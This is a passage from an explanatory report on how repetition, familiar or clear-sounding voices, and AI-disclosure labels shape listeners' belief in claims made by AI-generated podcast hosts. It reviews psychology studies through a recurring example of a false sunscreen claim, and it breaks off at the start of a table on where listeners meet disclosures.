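In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised ratings of general opinions, political opinions and true facts by 0.12 points each. This was below the 0.2 points that Riesthuis and Woods had set as the smallest difference they would care about. So repetition may slightly raise ratings of opinions when people don't notice that the statements are opinions. A half-attentive listener is unlikely to stop and classify a host's remarks, and a remark such as "sunscreen is the worst thing you can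 put on a child" mixes fact and opinion.

Repetition has a clearer effect on factual claims that people are inclined to reject. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), people who accepted climate science saw claims, some typical of climate scientists and some of sceptics. Fifteen minutes later, they rated repeated sceptical claims higher than new ones by 0.48 points on a six-point scale in the first experiment (47 people) and 0.63 in the second (110 people).

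Even so, repeated sceptical claims seemed less true than scientists' claims that participants hadn't seen before. Everyone saw both kinds of claim, so the experiments can't show whether repetition made anyone less concerned about the climate. Repetition may have made individual claims more credible without changing people's overall position.

### Repetition in daily life

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel exposed people to repeated statements outside the laboratory. They texted participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days, and participants replied with how interesting they found each one. On the 16th day, 435 participants rated the truth of ten key statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting that final survey.

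Based on how the researchers coded the number of views, each doubling raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. A statement that people had seen 16 times therefore scored about one point higher than a new one, although the article's own wording implies a rise of about 0.7. True and false statements gained equally. Spacing the messages days apart instead of sending them on consecutive days made no clear difference, but the consecutive messages also came closer to the survey, which may have hidden a benefit of spacing.

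Fazio and colleagues then tried to reproduce this curve with a computer model of memory. In the simpler version, each message leaves a copy that keeps 60% of the statement's features. When the statement returns, the model compares it with every stored copy, cubes each similarity score and adds up the results. Each copy contributes about:

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

People's ratings levelled off long before the fifteenth repetition, although 15 equally good copies of a statement in memory would produce 15 times as much familiarity as one. The model fitted the ratings far better when each repetition left a poorer copy than the last, perhaps because people pay less attention to what they have already heard. If so, the tenth mention of a claim on a podcast may add little because the listener is barely paying attention.

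Participants read these messages during their daily lives, but they had to pay enough attention to each one to rate it, and they earned five cents per reply. The exposure was more like reading a notification than having a podcast on in the background. A 1994 experiment came closer to background exposure, using trivia posters hung around a college campus. Fazio and colleagues report that the posters raised belief in the statements, but only two statements were repeated, and it is unclear how often anyone saw them.

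The closest test with AI-written text is *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, which used claims from two real disinformation campaigns. Participants were more likely to recall the messages when AI had paraphrased them than when the same wording was repeated. Better recall doesn't necessarily mean stronger belief, and some participants may already have known the claims well.

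### Sharing, money and decisions

*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repeating a claim affects people's willingness to share it. The study's 160 participants saw health statements, such as that better health requires giving up sugar entirely. They later rated how much they wanted to share these statements and new ones with people who might take part the next day. On a scale from 1 to 100, willingness to share false statements averaged 27.8 for repeated ones and 25.8 for new ones.

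That two-point difference is small compared with the 26-point gap between true and false statements. A second experiment, in which 100 people imagined running a Twitter account about general knowledge, also found a small increase. In both experiments, the rise in perceived accuracy statistically accounted for the rise in sharing. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, because Vellani and colleagues measured accuracy and sharing with ratings from the same people.

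Participants also had the statement in front of them when they decided whether to share it, so familiarity alone could explain the result. A listener who wants to warn a friend about sunscreen has to remember the claim without help.

People rate repeated statements as truer even when they are paid to be accurate. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) attached a financial reward to every truth judgment and still found the effect, so participants in such experiments are probably not just answering carelessly. But people who trust a feeling of familiarity would also rely on it when money is at stake, so the result doesn't show whether they believe the statements or only find them familiar.

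Another experiment with financial rewards suggests that the form of a falsehood matters. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false numbers changed people's beliefs little or not at all, while false stories had a substantial effect. The experiment did not test repetition, but a podcast host who tells a false story about a child's rash after a day at the beach may affect listeners' beliefs more than one who quotes a made-up statistic.

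There is less evidence on consequential decisions. In the crime-report experiments by Gilbert and colleagues and by Pantazi and colleagues, false statements changed people's judgments of the criminals, which requires using a statement and not just recognising it. But participants made these judgments soon after a single exposure, and the judgments had no consequences for anyone. Mikell and Powell cite a survey in which people who marked even one false claim about vaccines as accurate were nearly twice as likely to be unvaccinated against COVID-19. Some of them may have decided against the vaccine first and accepted the claim afterwards.

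Repetition can even weaken the response that a belief would normally produce. In another text-message experiment, Pillai and colleagues (2023) sent people news headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. They report that repetition made invented wrongdoing seem truer but also made people care less about it. A listener who keeps hearing that sunscreen makers hid a danger might become more convinced but less angry.

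### How long the effect lasts

Repetition can affect truth ratings for months. Fazio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a statement still seemed truer three months after people first saw it. They also cite a more recent experiment that varied the delay, in which the effect was largest within minutes and smaller after days or weeks. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) reports that the effect was still present after a month.

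In all these cases, the researchers showed people the statement again before asking about it. The results show that a trace survives for weeks, but not that the trace influenced anything before people saw the statement again. The evidence for inference covers much shorter periods, since Mikell and Powell tested everyone in the same session as the exposure.

Garcia-Marques and colleagues tested contradictions both immediately and after a week. *Hearing a statement now and believing the opposite later*, as their article is titled, suggests that the immediate fall in ratings had reversed by then. If so, the woman who hears that sunscreen is dangerous may doubt a reassuring headline that evening, but find it more believable a week later because the subject is familiar and she has forgotten which side she heard.

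## How repeated hearing makes voices and hosts more liked and trusted

A listener can forget everything a podcast host said and still come to like the host's voice. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, even without any reward or information, which he called the mere exposure effect. The effect could influence belief indirectly if people come to trust a voice they like and then believe what it says.

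The effect doesn't seem to require memory. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) describes a 1980 experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed polygons at participants five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Participants then saw pairs of polygons, one old and one new. They preferred the old one 60% of the time but identified it as the more familiar only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

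There are two main explanations for why repetition increases liking. On the fluency account, repetition makes something easier to process, much as it does for truth ratings, and people mistake that ease for liking unless they remember the earlier encounters and realise where it comes from. On the two-factor account, people are wary of anything new and like it more as the wariness fades, until they get bored. On both accounts, close attention could limit the gain in liking, because it improves memory of the earlier encounters and brings boredom on sooner.

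A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking generally rose with repetition and then fell. This pattern appeared for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. People may still tire of sounds under some conditions, since an average over many experiments can hide such a decline. Even with images, repetition doesn't always increase liking. It did not make photographs of faces more likeable in a study of younger and older adults reported by The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society.

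### Music in the background

Szpunar and colleagues compared background listening with close listening in three experiments on 150 students. The background listeners heard a recording of Stephen King's *The Green Mile* in their right ear. They pressed one button whenever the narrator said "the" and another for "and", and they counted each "but". They also expected a memory test on the story, which never came. Music played more quietly in their left ear, and the experimenters told them to ignore it.

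The close listeners heard only the music. In the first experiment they counted the notes in each sequence, and in the other two they identified the instrument playing the melody. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they liked old and new pieces, from 1 to 7, and then rated how sure they were that they had heard each one in the exposure phase.

| Music | Times heard | Liking after close listening | Liking after background listening | Recognition after background listening |
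|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, mechanical piano sequences | 4, 16 or 64 | No change | Rose | None |
| 15-second excerpts from orchestral recordings | 2, 8 or 32 | Rose, then fell back to the starting level | Rose at every step | Weak |
| Short sequences on six instruments | 4, 16 or 64 | Rose slightly, then fell slightly | Rose | Weak |

The contrast was clearest for the orchestral music. Close listeners' average ratings ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 and peaked after eight hearings. After 32 hearings, they liked the excerpts no more than ones they had never heard. Background listeners liked the excerpts more with each increase in exposure, although their confidence that they had heard an excerpt before stayed between 4 and 5 on the seven-point scale. Close listeners' confidence rose from below 2 for new excerpts to almost 7 for the most repeated ones. A later experiment with happy- and sad-sounding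 music found the same difference between background and close listening.

Neither explanation fits all the results. The fluency account fits the piano sequences, which background listeners came to like without recognising them. But it predicts that liking falls as recognition improves, and in the other two experiments background listeners' liking and recognition rose together. Boredom explains the decline in liking among close listeners, but not why liking could rise without recognition.

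Greenwald and Leavitt mentioned a report about melodies played to an ignored ear. Szpunar and colleagues came close to replicating it, although their students could hear the music and may sometimes have listened to it. Each group had only 20 to 30 students, who gave their ratings within minutes.

The repetition was also far more concentrated than in ordinary life. In the orchestral experiment, students heard about 21 minutes of music, and eight of those minutes were a single excerpt played 32 times. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017), participants heard each piece 28 times over about four weeks, or roughly once a day. Their liking rose throughout, for both simple and complex music. A theme tune that someone hears once a day while washing up may therefore take a long time to become tiresome.

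However, Szpunar and colleagues played music in the background while students attended to speech. Their results show that people can come to like background music, but they don't show whether the same is true of a background voice, such as a host's.

### Voices heard again

With voices, a little repetition may reduce liking. In the main study in *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices*, 238 university students heard people speak sentences. They preferred new voices to those they had heard two or five times, but preferred voices they had heard eight times to new ones. The researchers suggest that a voice can be familiar enough to seem odd but not familiar enough to be pleasant. A second study, with 88 students and single words, produced too little data to show whether this pattern holds.

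These numbers are hard to apply to podcasts. If each sentence counts as an exposure, a listener gets past the early drop in liking in the first minute of an episode. If each listening session counts as one, she might like a host less after two episodes than she did at first, and stop listening before she comes to like the voice.

*The Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech for Second Language Listening* (2023) reports a small test with 25 Japanese students of English. The students heard stock English phrases twice, sometimes in the same synthetic voice and sometimes in a different one. They rated phrases they already knew well as more likable when the voice stayed the same. Because these were language learners rating phrases, the result is weak evidence of how people come to feel about a host.

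If liking does depend on hearing the same voice, a producer who wants listeners to grow fond of a host would do better to keep one voice. A hundred AI hosts can make a claim seem widely held, but listeners would hear each of them less than they would hear a single host.

### From a familiar voice to a trusted one

There is little evidence that a familiar voice sounds more trustworthy. *How does familiarity with a voice affect trait judgements?* (2021) compared listeners who knew a set of voices, from laboratory training or a television show, with listeners who did not. Across three experiments, familiarity had no systematic effect on impressions of the speakers' character. The experiments mainly tested whether familiarity makes these impressions more consistent from one recording to the next, so they were not designed to detect a small rise in trust.

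What listners know about a speaker seems to matter more. *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker*, a review of research on voices and emotion, describes related work in which people learned voices along with short descriptions of the speakers. They gave higher trustworthiness ratings when the description was favourable. An AI host's biography can be entirely invented, as those of Inception Point AI's hosts were. If the sunscreen host mentions a daughter who burns easily, listeners may trust her more than they would from her voice alone, even though the daughter doesn't exist.

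Regular listeners often feel that they know a host they have never met. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this one-sided bond with radio and television performers a parasocial relationship. Podcasts seem well suited to it, since a listener may hear the same person for hours every week. But listeners have to take in and remember things about a host's life to feel that they know the host. Background listening may therefore make people fond of a voice more readily than it makes them feel like the host's friend. The experiments on voice familiarity did not measure parasocial bonds, so they can't show whether an AI host creates them as easily as a human one.

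People also overestimate how much familiarity with a speaker helps them detect lies. In *Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, Cash, Spenard and Russell asked participants to judge whether speakers were lying. Participants thought they were most accurate with people they already knew. They were more accurate with those people than with strangers, but no more accurate than with speakers they had only got to know during the experiment. They were also more likely to believe practised statements, whether or not the statements were true and however well they knew the speaker. A synthetic host can deliver any script as smoothly as a practised speaker, unless the system glitches or the producer adds hesitations like those of The Washington Post's hosts.

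Trusting a voice may not affect people's decisions. In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, people played an investment game with a partner who spoke in either a cheerful or a neutral voice, and the voice had no effect on how much they invested. But *Influence of strangers' vocal attractiveness on adolescents' epistemic trust* cites an earlier experiment in which high-pitched or slow speech did increase investment.

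Familiarity with a voice could still help a claim by making it easier to hear. In *Familiar Voices Are More Intelligible*, people who had known each other for at least six months understood each other better than they understood strangers when other people were talking. The benefit could remain even when the researchers altered a voice so that the listener no longer recognised it. A regular listener may likewise understand a favourite host better than an unfamiliar one while family members are talking, and so take in more of the host's claims, true or false.

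*Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* found that listeners rated speakers they found easier to follow as warmer and more competent. The relationship was weak, with effort and intelligibility accounting for about 2% to 7% of the variation in these ratings (correlations of roughly 0.13 to 0.26).

### Sound quality and credibility

The evidence is stronger that clear sound makes a speaker seem more credible. In *Good Sound, Good Research*, Newman and Schwarz played people the same conference talks and interviews from the American radio programme *Science Friday* in good or poor audio quality. With poor audio, people thought less of both the researchers and their research. The radio experiment is close to listening to a podcast. Its 99 participants heard two- to three-minute clips of a geneticist and a physicist, according to USC Today.

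Robert Walter-Terrill, Joan Danielle Ongchoco and Brian Scholl extended the finding to synthetic speech in 2025. They recruited more than 5,100 people online, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. Each person heard one short scripted recording, in which the speaker applied for a job, introduced themselves as a possible romantic partner or described a car accident. Some recordings were clear and others sounded tinny, as if from a cheap microphone. Listeners rated the speakers in the tinny recordings as less hireable, desirable, credible and intelligent, whether the voice was human or computer-generated.

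A smaller replication, Barnstone's (2025) *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, found no clear effect. It used the original recordings of the job application and analysed answers from 217 people. The effect of clear sound on hiring ratings was 0.14, compared with 0.35 for the human voice and 0.43 for the computer voice in the original experiments. Barnstone's figures imply an interval from about −0.13 to 0.41, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as the original.

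It is also unclear whether poor sound lowers ratings only by making speech feel harder to process. Walter-Terrill and colleagues took care that listeners understood both versions equally well, but Barnstone's participants said they understood 92% of the tinny recording and 97% of the clear one. Some of Barnstone's participants may therefore have rated the speaker lower because they missed words.

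Clear sound doesn't seem to improve impressions of a speaker mainly by making the speaker more likeable. In two experiments reported in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, better sound and picture raised ratings of how hireable candidates were, with an effect size of 0.44. Likeability ratings rose less, from 6.72 to 6.96, a difference that could be due to chance. A voice can therefore become more credible without being liked more, and the reverse may also be true.

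Knowing that the equipment is to blame for poor audio may not do much to stop listeners from judging the speaker for it. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption*, Brown, McLennan and colleagues told participants in a mock virtual court about the source of poor audio before they listened, but the participants still judged speakers with poor sound more harshly. In *Zoom and Gloom*, Brown (2025) found that people knew audio quality could sway them and thought it swayed others more, but did not correct for it. So a running tap could make a host slightly less convincing even to a listener who knows the noise comes from her own sink.

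These studies mostly measure opinions of the speaker, not belief in a particular claim. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) measured belief in claims directly in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* and found that people judged trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" as less true when a non-native speaker said them. Lev-Ari and Keysar attributed this to the extra difficulty of understanding the accent. But *Task-dependent consequences of disfluency in perception of native and non-native speech* found no evidence that listeners rated native speakers as more credible, even though listeners rated them as more fluent.

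An unfamiliar kind of voice can also make people like what it describes less. In five studies with 3,684 adults, *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) found that people rated products less favourably when they couldn't easily classify the narrator's voice as male or female. Unfamiliarity with such voices best explained the effect, and the researchers conclude that more exposure could overcome it. Few other findings connect familiarity with a type of voice to opinions about what it describes, though these opinions were about products, not factual claims.

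Recording clean audio used to require a decent microphone and a quiet room, so clean sound was some evidence that a show had money or care behind it. Synthetic speech can sound clean without either. If clean audio makes speakers more credible, an episode about sunscreen that cost five cents to make may gain some of the credibility that a professional studio used to provide.

### Synthetic and human voices

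People generally rated older synthetic voices less favourably than human ones and found them harder to process, but some newer ones do better. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, generic AI voices were rated more trustworthy than human voices on average (57.9 against 53.8) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). Voice clones, which copy a particular person's voice, also scored slightly higher than human voices for trustworthiness, but that difference could be due to chance.

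In Barnstone's study, by contrast, participants gave the human applicant an average hiring rating of 74 out of 100 and the computer-voiced one 59. The computer voice, which came from Amazon's Polly software, was clearly artificial, and participants may also have disliked an applicant letting a computer speak for them. Together, the two studies suggest that trust depends on the particular voice and on why people think it is being used. So the objections to AI hosts in the Sounds Profitable survey don't rule out trust in a particular AI host, such as one that a listener takes for a human.

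A synthetic voice can also be fitted to the listener. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* reports an experiment in which about 100 German participants liked and trusted other people's voices more when the voices were closer to their own, as measured by AI. All the voices were human, but a company with a recording of a customer's speech could in principle generate a host who sounds a little like her.

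Listeners could also extend their trust in a human host to a clone of the host's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants typically judged a real recording and its clone to be the same speaker in about 83% of pairs. If a trusted presenter's clone made the sunscreen claim, a busy listener would probably think the presenter had said it and connect it with whatever she knew and felt about them.

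### How much liking could add to belief

The evidence for the path from repeated hearing to belief comes from different kinds of material:

| Link | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background repetition raises liking | Music | Liking rose in all three experiments |
| Repetition raises liking for a voice | Human speech | Higher after eight hearings, lower after two or five |
| Repetition in one voice raises liking | Synthetic speech | Higher for well-known phrases, in one small study |
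| A familiar voice seems more trustworthy | Human speech | No systematic effect |
| Clear sound raises credibility | Human and synthetic speech | Higher in large studies, unclear in a small replication |
| An easily understood voice makes claims seem truer | Human speech | Conflicting results for accents |

Even if every link held, the whole effect would probably be small, because each link passes on only part of the change before it. Suppose that months of background listening raise a woman's liking for a host by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that a quarter of that change carries over to trust, and a quarter of the change in trust carries over to belief in what the host says. These fractions are invented, but a quarter is close to the strongest correlation in the study of accents. The effect on belief would be:

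0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

An effect of 0.03 is about a twelfth of the 0.37 that Ye and colleagues found for repeating a statement once. But repetition helps only statements that the listener has already heard, or ones much like them. A well-liked voice could add 0.03 to every claim the host makes, including the first mention of nanoparticles.

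## What labels, warnings and corrections do for inattentive listeners

A clear or familiar voice can lead listeners to trust a host more than they should, and a label gives them a reason to be more cautious. Suppose the sunscreen podcast opens with an announcement that its voices are AI-generated. For the announcement to help, the woman at the sink has to notice and understand it, connect it with the claim about nanoparticles several minutes later, and remember that connection when she is in the pharmacy a month afterwards.

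Any of these steps can fail. In an invented example, her chances of succeeding at each one, if she gets that far, are 60%, 90%, 50% and 30%. The announcement then plays a part in her decision about 8% of the time:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08

Making the announcement impossible to miss would raise this to only about 14%. The claim itself can influence her more easily, just by feeling familiar.

### Remembering the claim but not the source

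In 1992 Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci argued that two kinds of memory affect how true a repeated statement seems. One is recollection of who said it and whether that speaker was reliable, which takes some effort. The other is a sense of familiarity, which arises automatically. The researchers separated the two by telling participants which sources gave true statements and which gave false ones.

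Let R be the chance that a person recollects the source, and F the chance that she calls the statement true on familiarity alone when she doesn't. The chance that she calls it true is then:

- From a reliable source: R + (1 − R) × F
- From an unreliable source: (1 − R) × F

Suppose a listener calls new statements true half the time. Soon after she hears a statement from an unreliable source, the chance that she remembers the source and rejects the statement (R) is 0.6. If she doesn't remember the source, the chance that the statement feels familiar and she calls it true (F) is also 0.6, so she calls it true 24% of the time. A month later, R has dropped to 0.1 and F is unchanged. She now calls the statement true 54% of the time, slightly more often than she does a new one. This happens only if she forgets the source faster than the statement. If F had also dropped, to 0.5, the figure would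 be 45%, which is lower than for a new statement.

Students in *Reading is believing* read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source. Statements they had read several times seemed more valid, whichever source they came from, even if the students knew beforehand which source was reliable. This happened when they had little memory of the statements or their source. Repetition helped them remember who had said what, but they remembered the unreliable source no better than the reliable one, so people apparently don't take special care to remember that a source was bad.

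Forgetting the source is probably not the main reason why repetition generally makes statements more believable. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that if it were, the effect should grow over time as people forget where they came across a statement. The experiments that Ye and colleagues pooled show no such growth. But most of those experiments gave participants no reason to distrust the source, so forgetting it could hardly have made the statements more credible. The danger of forgetting the source applies mainly to claims that people had a reason to doubt.

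### The sleeper effect

In what psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people lose track of their reason for discounting it. The name comes from research on American soldiers during the Second World War. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, recount that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on soldiers' opinions nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

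Carl Hovland, who discovered the effect with his colleagues, proposed that people remember both the message and its untrustworthy source, but that the source no longer comes to mind when they think about the topic. He and his colleagues had first thought that people forgot the source, but in later experiments people could still recall it when asked. So the woman might correctly say that the podcast had an AI host if someone asked her, and still not think of that at the pharmacy.

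The effect was hard to reproduce. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably only when participants noted a message's important arguments, were given a reason to doubt it afterwards, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. They suggested the timing matters because what people learn first influences them for longer than what they learn last.

A sleeper effect also requires a message that would be persuasive on its own and a reason for doubt strong enough to suppress its effect at first. Two results that Kumkale and Albarracín list from a 1978 study by Gruder and colleagues show why. When a disclaimer followed a message about the four-day working week, it at first cancelled the message's effect (−0.01 standard deviations), and persuasion later rose by 0.44. When a disclaimer followed a message about a traffic rule, the message still had an initial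 effect of 0.33, and persuasion did not rise further.

Across all the experiments in the meta-analysis, people given a reason to doubt a message became more persuaded over time by only about 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from just above zero to about 0.14. This average includes many experiments that did not meet the conditions for the effect. The groups given a reason for doubt averaged only 27 people, too few to detect even an effect of 0.20. Almost all the messages were written, usually a page or two long, and nearly all participants read them in laboratories or classrooms.

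The delayed rise in persuasion, known as the sleeper effect, was larger among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message, so distracted listeners should be less prone to it than attentive ones. But if a listener misses the disclosure, it can't make her doubt the claim, so the claim can influence her from the start.

A disclosure in the closing credits comes closest to the conditions for a sleeper effect, at least for someone who has followed the episode. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, people who learn about a speaker's credibility early can build it into their understanding of what the speaker describes, but people who learn about it late have already formed that understanding. They store the new information separately, with only a temporary link between the two. The researchers expected 45 minutes to be enough for the link to fade.

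*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on false news helped only briefly. It gives the example of someone who sees a story with a "disputed" tag and later receives the same story from a friend without the tag. Claims heard in audio are more likely to lose their labels this way, because someone who repeats a podcast's claim over dinner is unlikely to repeat the disclosure too.

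### Cues that a statement is false

Ye and colleagues pooled experiments in which people learned during the exposure phase that particular statements were false. As a group, these cues slightly reversed the effect of repetition. The average was −0.18 (95% interval −0.33 to −0.03, from 40 effects), compared with 0.43 in experiments with no cue. Repeated statements therefore seemed a little less true than new ones. The type of cue appeared to matter a great deal:

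| Cue of falsity | Figure (g) | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "false" or "disputed" | 0.04 | −0.29 to 0.38 | 5 |
| Qualifier, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | −0.87 to −0.29 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 | 16 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 | −1.44 to −0.39 | 2 |
| Delayed feedback | −1.12 | −1.51 to −0.73 | 7 |

These figures make more sense as changes from experiments with no cue than as the effects of repetition that remained after each cue. Weighted by the number of effects, they average −0.68, which is far from −0.18 but close to the difference of −0.66 that Ye and colleagues found between false cues and no cue. On this reading, an unreliable source lowers the effect of repetition from 0.43 to about −0.30, while a label, at 0.04, leaves it roughly where it was. On the other reading, labels would have removed nearly all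 of the effect.

Five effects are too few to conclude that labels don't work. Ye and colleagues mention an experiment in which a note that fact-checkers disputed a headline did little to reduce the effect of repetition, while a plain "false" label eliminated it. Averaging vague and blunt labels together could hide this difference.

With feedback, people learned that a statement was false after they had encountered it, either immediately or at the end of the exposure phase. Feedback at the end resembles a host correcting a mistake before signing off. Ye and colleagues judge that current evidence doesn't support some communicators' worry that corrections backfire by repeating the false claim. A bigger problem for podcasts is that a correction in next week's episode reaches only people who play that episode and are listening when the correction is made.

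The source cues in experiments were often much stronger than those a podcast listener gets. For example, an experimenter might announce that every statement in a woman's voice was false, so participants who remembered hearing a statement in that voice knew it was false. A label couldn't truthfully describe everything an AI host says as false, because some of it will be true.

General warnings made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition. The effect was 0.34 when experimenters warned participants before the exposure phase that some statements might be false, and 0.44 when they didn't. For warnings before the test phase, the figures were 0.38 and 0.37. Once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments, the first difference shrank to well within what chance could produce. However, one experiment by Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning before exposure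 helped. A notice at the start of an episode that "AI can make mistakes" is also a general warning, and listeners would have to work out which sentences it applied to.

Ye and colleagues excluded experiments that showed a cue during the test phase, so all these results depend on what participants remembered. A cue at the moment of decision would not rely on memory. If the woman searched for "nanoparticles sunscreen" on her phone at the pharmacy and the first result explained that the claim was false, it would not matter whether she had heard a disclosure while washing up.

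### "Made by AI" and "false"

Most new rules require creators to disclose that they used AI, which doesn't mean that their claims are false. Human hosts also make mistakes, and AI-made shows can be accurate, as Durham News Today mostly was when it repeated a student newspaper's article. An AI label is evidence that a claim is false only to the extent that AI-made material is less accurate than other material.

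In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested how such a label affects persuasion. Their 1,601 American participants each read one message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote all the messages. One group was told that the author was an expert AI model, another that the author was a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author.

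The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the AI-label group, 94.6% of participants believed the label, yet their support was 0.11 points higher than that of people who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have removed at most about 18% of the messages' effect. It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it.

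Participants gave their answers right after reading, so forgetting can't explain the result. They knew AI had written the message and still found it persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels may have had especially little effect because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which people can weigh regardless of the author.

However, the test was mild. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages, which left less for suspicious readers to catch. And 31% of people who saw no label already thought AI had written the message. The data are from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

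Labels had more effect on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated pictures. Participants completed an unrelated task after seeing a post and then rated how much they believed its main claim. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "false" label by 0.23 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label made little difference to whether people said they would share the post.

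The two results are compatible if people use a label to judge what kind of evidence they have. A photograph is evidence of an event only if the event took place in front of a camera, so learning that AI made the image removes most of its value. Learning that AI wrote an argument for paying athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse. Synthetic speech can resemble either the photograph or the argument. If a recording seems to capture a health official admitting that sunscreen is dangerous, an AI label removes its value as evidence. If a host explains why nanoparticles might be harmful, the label changes much less, though it should make listeners doubt the host's story about a daughter who burns easily.

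In other experiments, people judged arguments labeled as AI-generated less persuasive, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But how persuasive people find an argument can differ from how much it changes their opinion. In *From AI labels to trust*, labels on AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic but didn't directly change how much people trusted them or wanted to share them. The systematic review *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* found only ten studies of disclosure in news, and several didn't isolate the effect of disclosure.

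Labels can also mislead. In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, 433 people rated the credibility of AI-generated texts about science, with and without a disclosure label. The labels made true texts less credible and false ones more credible, according to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about the study. If that result holds for audio, announcing that the host is AI-generated could make the sunscreen claim more convincing.

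### Labels on spoken material

The only experiment here that used a complete AI-generated podcast also found that a label had an unintended effect. For *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played the same educational episode to 60 people, telling some that AI had made it and others that humans had. Those told that AI had made it reported less need to check the facts. They also tended to rate the hosts as more trustworthy and knowledgeable, though that difference could be due to chance.

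The participants were highly educated and well disposed towards AI, and Hebbel-Seeger suggests that good experiences with such tools had taught them to expect competence. Listeners who dislike AI hosts might react the other way, as readers did in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), a study of 40 people and AI-assisted news articles. They checked sources more often after a one-line disclosure, and more often still after a detailed one, but only the detailed one lowered their trust. A one-line disclosure would fit easily into radio or podcasts, but it would probably prompt less checking there, because someone listening while washing dishes is less likely to look up a source than a reader already at a screen.

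Without a label, listeners can't reliably tell that a voice is AI-generated. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, even participants who were listening for AI voices correctly identified them only about 60% of the time.

Besides protecting beliefs, disclosure is meant to let people avoid AI hosts if they object to them. In a test of AI voices on the radio, negative comments were mostly about trust, not sound quality, according to Radio Ink's *Study* (2026). "It feels like the station is lying to listeners," one person wrote. A label could meet that objection if listeners came across it, even if it didn't change their belief in any claim.

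### Where listeners would meet a disclosure

Since late 2025, Apple Podcasts has introduced and then widened a requirement to disclose AI use. An earlier version applied to shows that used AI for a "material portion" of their audio. The current version, in Apple's *Content Requirements*, covers any creator who uses AI to generate audio or video, including synthetic voices and AI-generated hosts. Creators must disclose this prominently in both the content and the metadata (such as the title and description) of every episode and show.

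The rule doesn't specify when in an episode the disclosure must come or how often. A host who mentions it once in the first ten seconds would seem to comply. A video podcast might also comply by showing a caption, which people who play videos without watching them would miss. The rule also doesn't appear to cover AI-written scripts that a human reads aloud, so a language model's false claim about sunscreen could reach listeners with no disclosure.

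Hosting companies, which store podcasts and send them to apps, have their own rules. Acast's *Community Guidelines* require a prominent disclosure in both the audio file and the description when AI generates a material portion of a podcast. This includes using AI to copy a host's voice for an episode or to translate a show. RSS.com asks creators to add an AI tag to each episode, which it passes on to directories, listeners and advertisers. Its guide, *AI-Generated Content in Podcasting* (2026), says tagging also keeps shows eligible for the company's paid advertising.

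In May 2026, Spotify had no specific rule discouraging AI-generated podcasts, only broader policies on misleading material, according to The Donut's newsletter item *Over a third of new podcast episodes are now AI-generated* (2026). Apple tells publishers on Apple News to mark AI-generated articles in the byline and metadata, but someone who reads only the headlines while scrolling may never see the byline.

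Whether a listener comes across any of these disclosures depends mostly on where they are:

| Where the disclosure is | Listener who starts halfway | Listener who never looks at the screen |
|---|---|---|
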